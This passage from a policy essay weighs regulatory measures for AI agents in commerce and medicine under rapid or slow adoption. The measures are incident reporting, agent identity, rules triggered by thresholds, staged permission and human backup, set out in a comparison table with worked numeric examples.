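These examples are a much stronger argument against rules that restrict what people may build than against a duty to keep records or to say who owns an agent, because a company can meet either duty with almost any design. But even a record-keeping rule can be expensive if it requires too much, as happened with the American stock market's order database.

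### Measures that suit both timelines

People who disagree about the speed of AI progress can still agree on what to do now. In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Kapoor and Narayanan wrote with three people who had co-written *AI 2027*. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May that both camps support transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but that they had yet to see concrete federal action.

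The table applies the same approach to agents in commerce.

| Measure | If adoption is rapid | If adoption is slow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows harms while people can still remove agents | Builds evidence for later laws | Victims may not notice the harm |
| Agent identity | Arrives before protocols become hard to change | Makes existing liability law easier to use | The first format may be a poor one |
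| Rules triggered by thresholds | Take effect quickly when needed | Cost little until then | They need reliable published data |
| Staged permission | Limits damage from early mistakes | Lets useful agents start before a full law exists | Small stages miss rare harms |
| Human backup | Keeps an emergency suspension possible | Helps with ordinary outages | Firms must pay for spare capacity |
| Detailed law on agent design | Probably arrives too late | Better to write it later | It may fix a mistake in place |
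| General slowdown of adoption | Gives other guardrails time to arrive | Mostly delays benefits | It is hard to enforce |

Incident reporting helps regulators learn faster from agents in use. Suppose a fault overcharges one buyer in 10,000, and 1% of those buyers complain. A regulator would get one complaint per million purchases, so a reporting system should check samples of agents' records as well as collect complaints. Such a system costs little to start and becomes more useful as adoption grows.

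Of these measures, agent identity has the best case for immediate work, because the window for protocol design seems to close early and the technical part can be quick. It requires only modest knowledge of how agents will behave, since investigators will want to know whose agent was involved whatever goes wrong. The main risk is choosing a bad format, which developers can reduce by letting agents agree on newer versions, as A2A already does.

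Rules triggered by thresholds let legislators do the slow political work before they know whether the rules will be needed. For example, a law could require payment companies to keep detailed records of agents' orders once agents handle 1% of online spending without individual approval. If politics and drafting take up three years of a four-year lead time, only one year remains after the trigger.

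That threshold has to be low enough to leave the year needed to bring the rule into force. If the share grew fivefold annually, it would go from 1% to 5% in that year. At 50% annual growth, the same rise would take four years. Such a law also needs a figure that nobody yet publishes, and companies might classify orders in ways that keep them below the line. Legislators could still back away from the rule when the share reaches the threshold, much as the EU postponed its high-risk rules.

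**Staged permission** lets an agent do more as evidence about it accumulates. Suppose a state let an AI system prescribe acne creams without a doctor's visit. A physician could approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review its decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a regular sample.

This resembles Acemoglu and Lensman's plan to let low-harm uses go first, but the early stages end after a set number of patients instead of on a set date. Close supervision therefore ends sooner when more people sign up, which is convenient for patients but risky if harms take months to appear. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 also has about a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. A minimum period for each stage would help catch slow harms, and continued sampling would help catch rare ones.

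States could supervise purchasing agents in a similar way. A person might approve an agent's first 1,000 orders, review the next 10,000 after they are placed and check a sample from then on, with a spending limit that rises at each stage. These stages would test one company's agents at a time, so they would miss problems that arise only when many companies' agents deal with one another. SIPRI's neutral test environments would be a better place to look for those problems.
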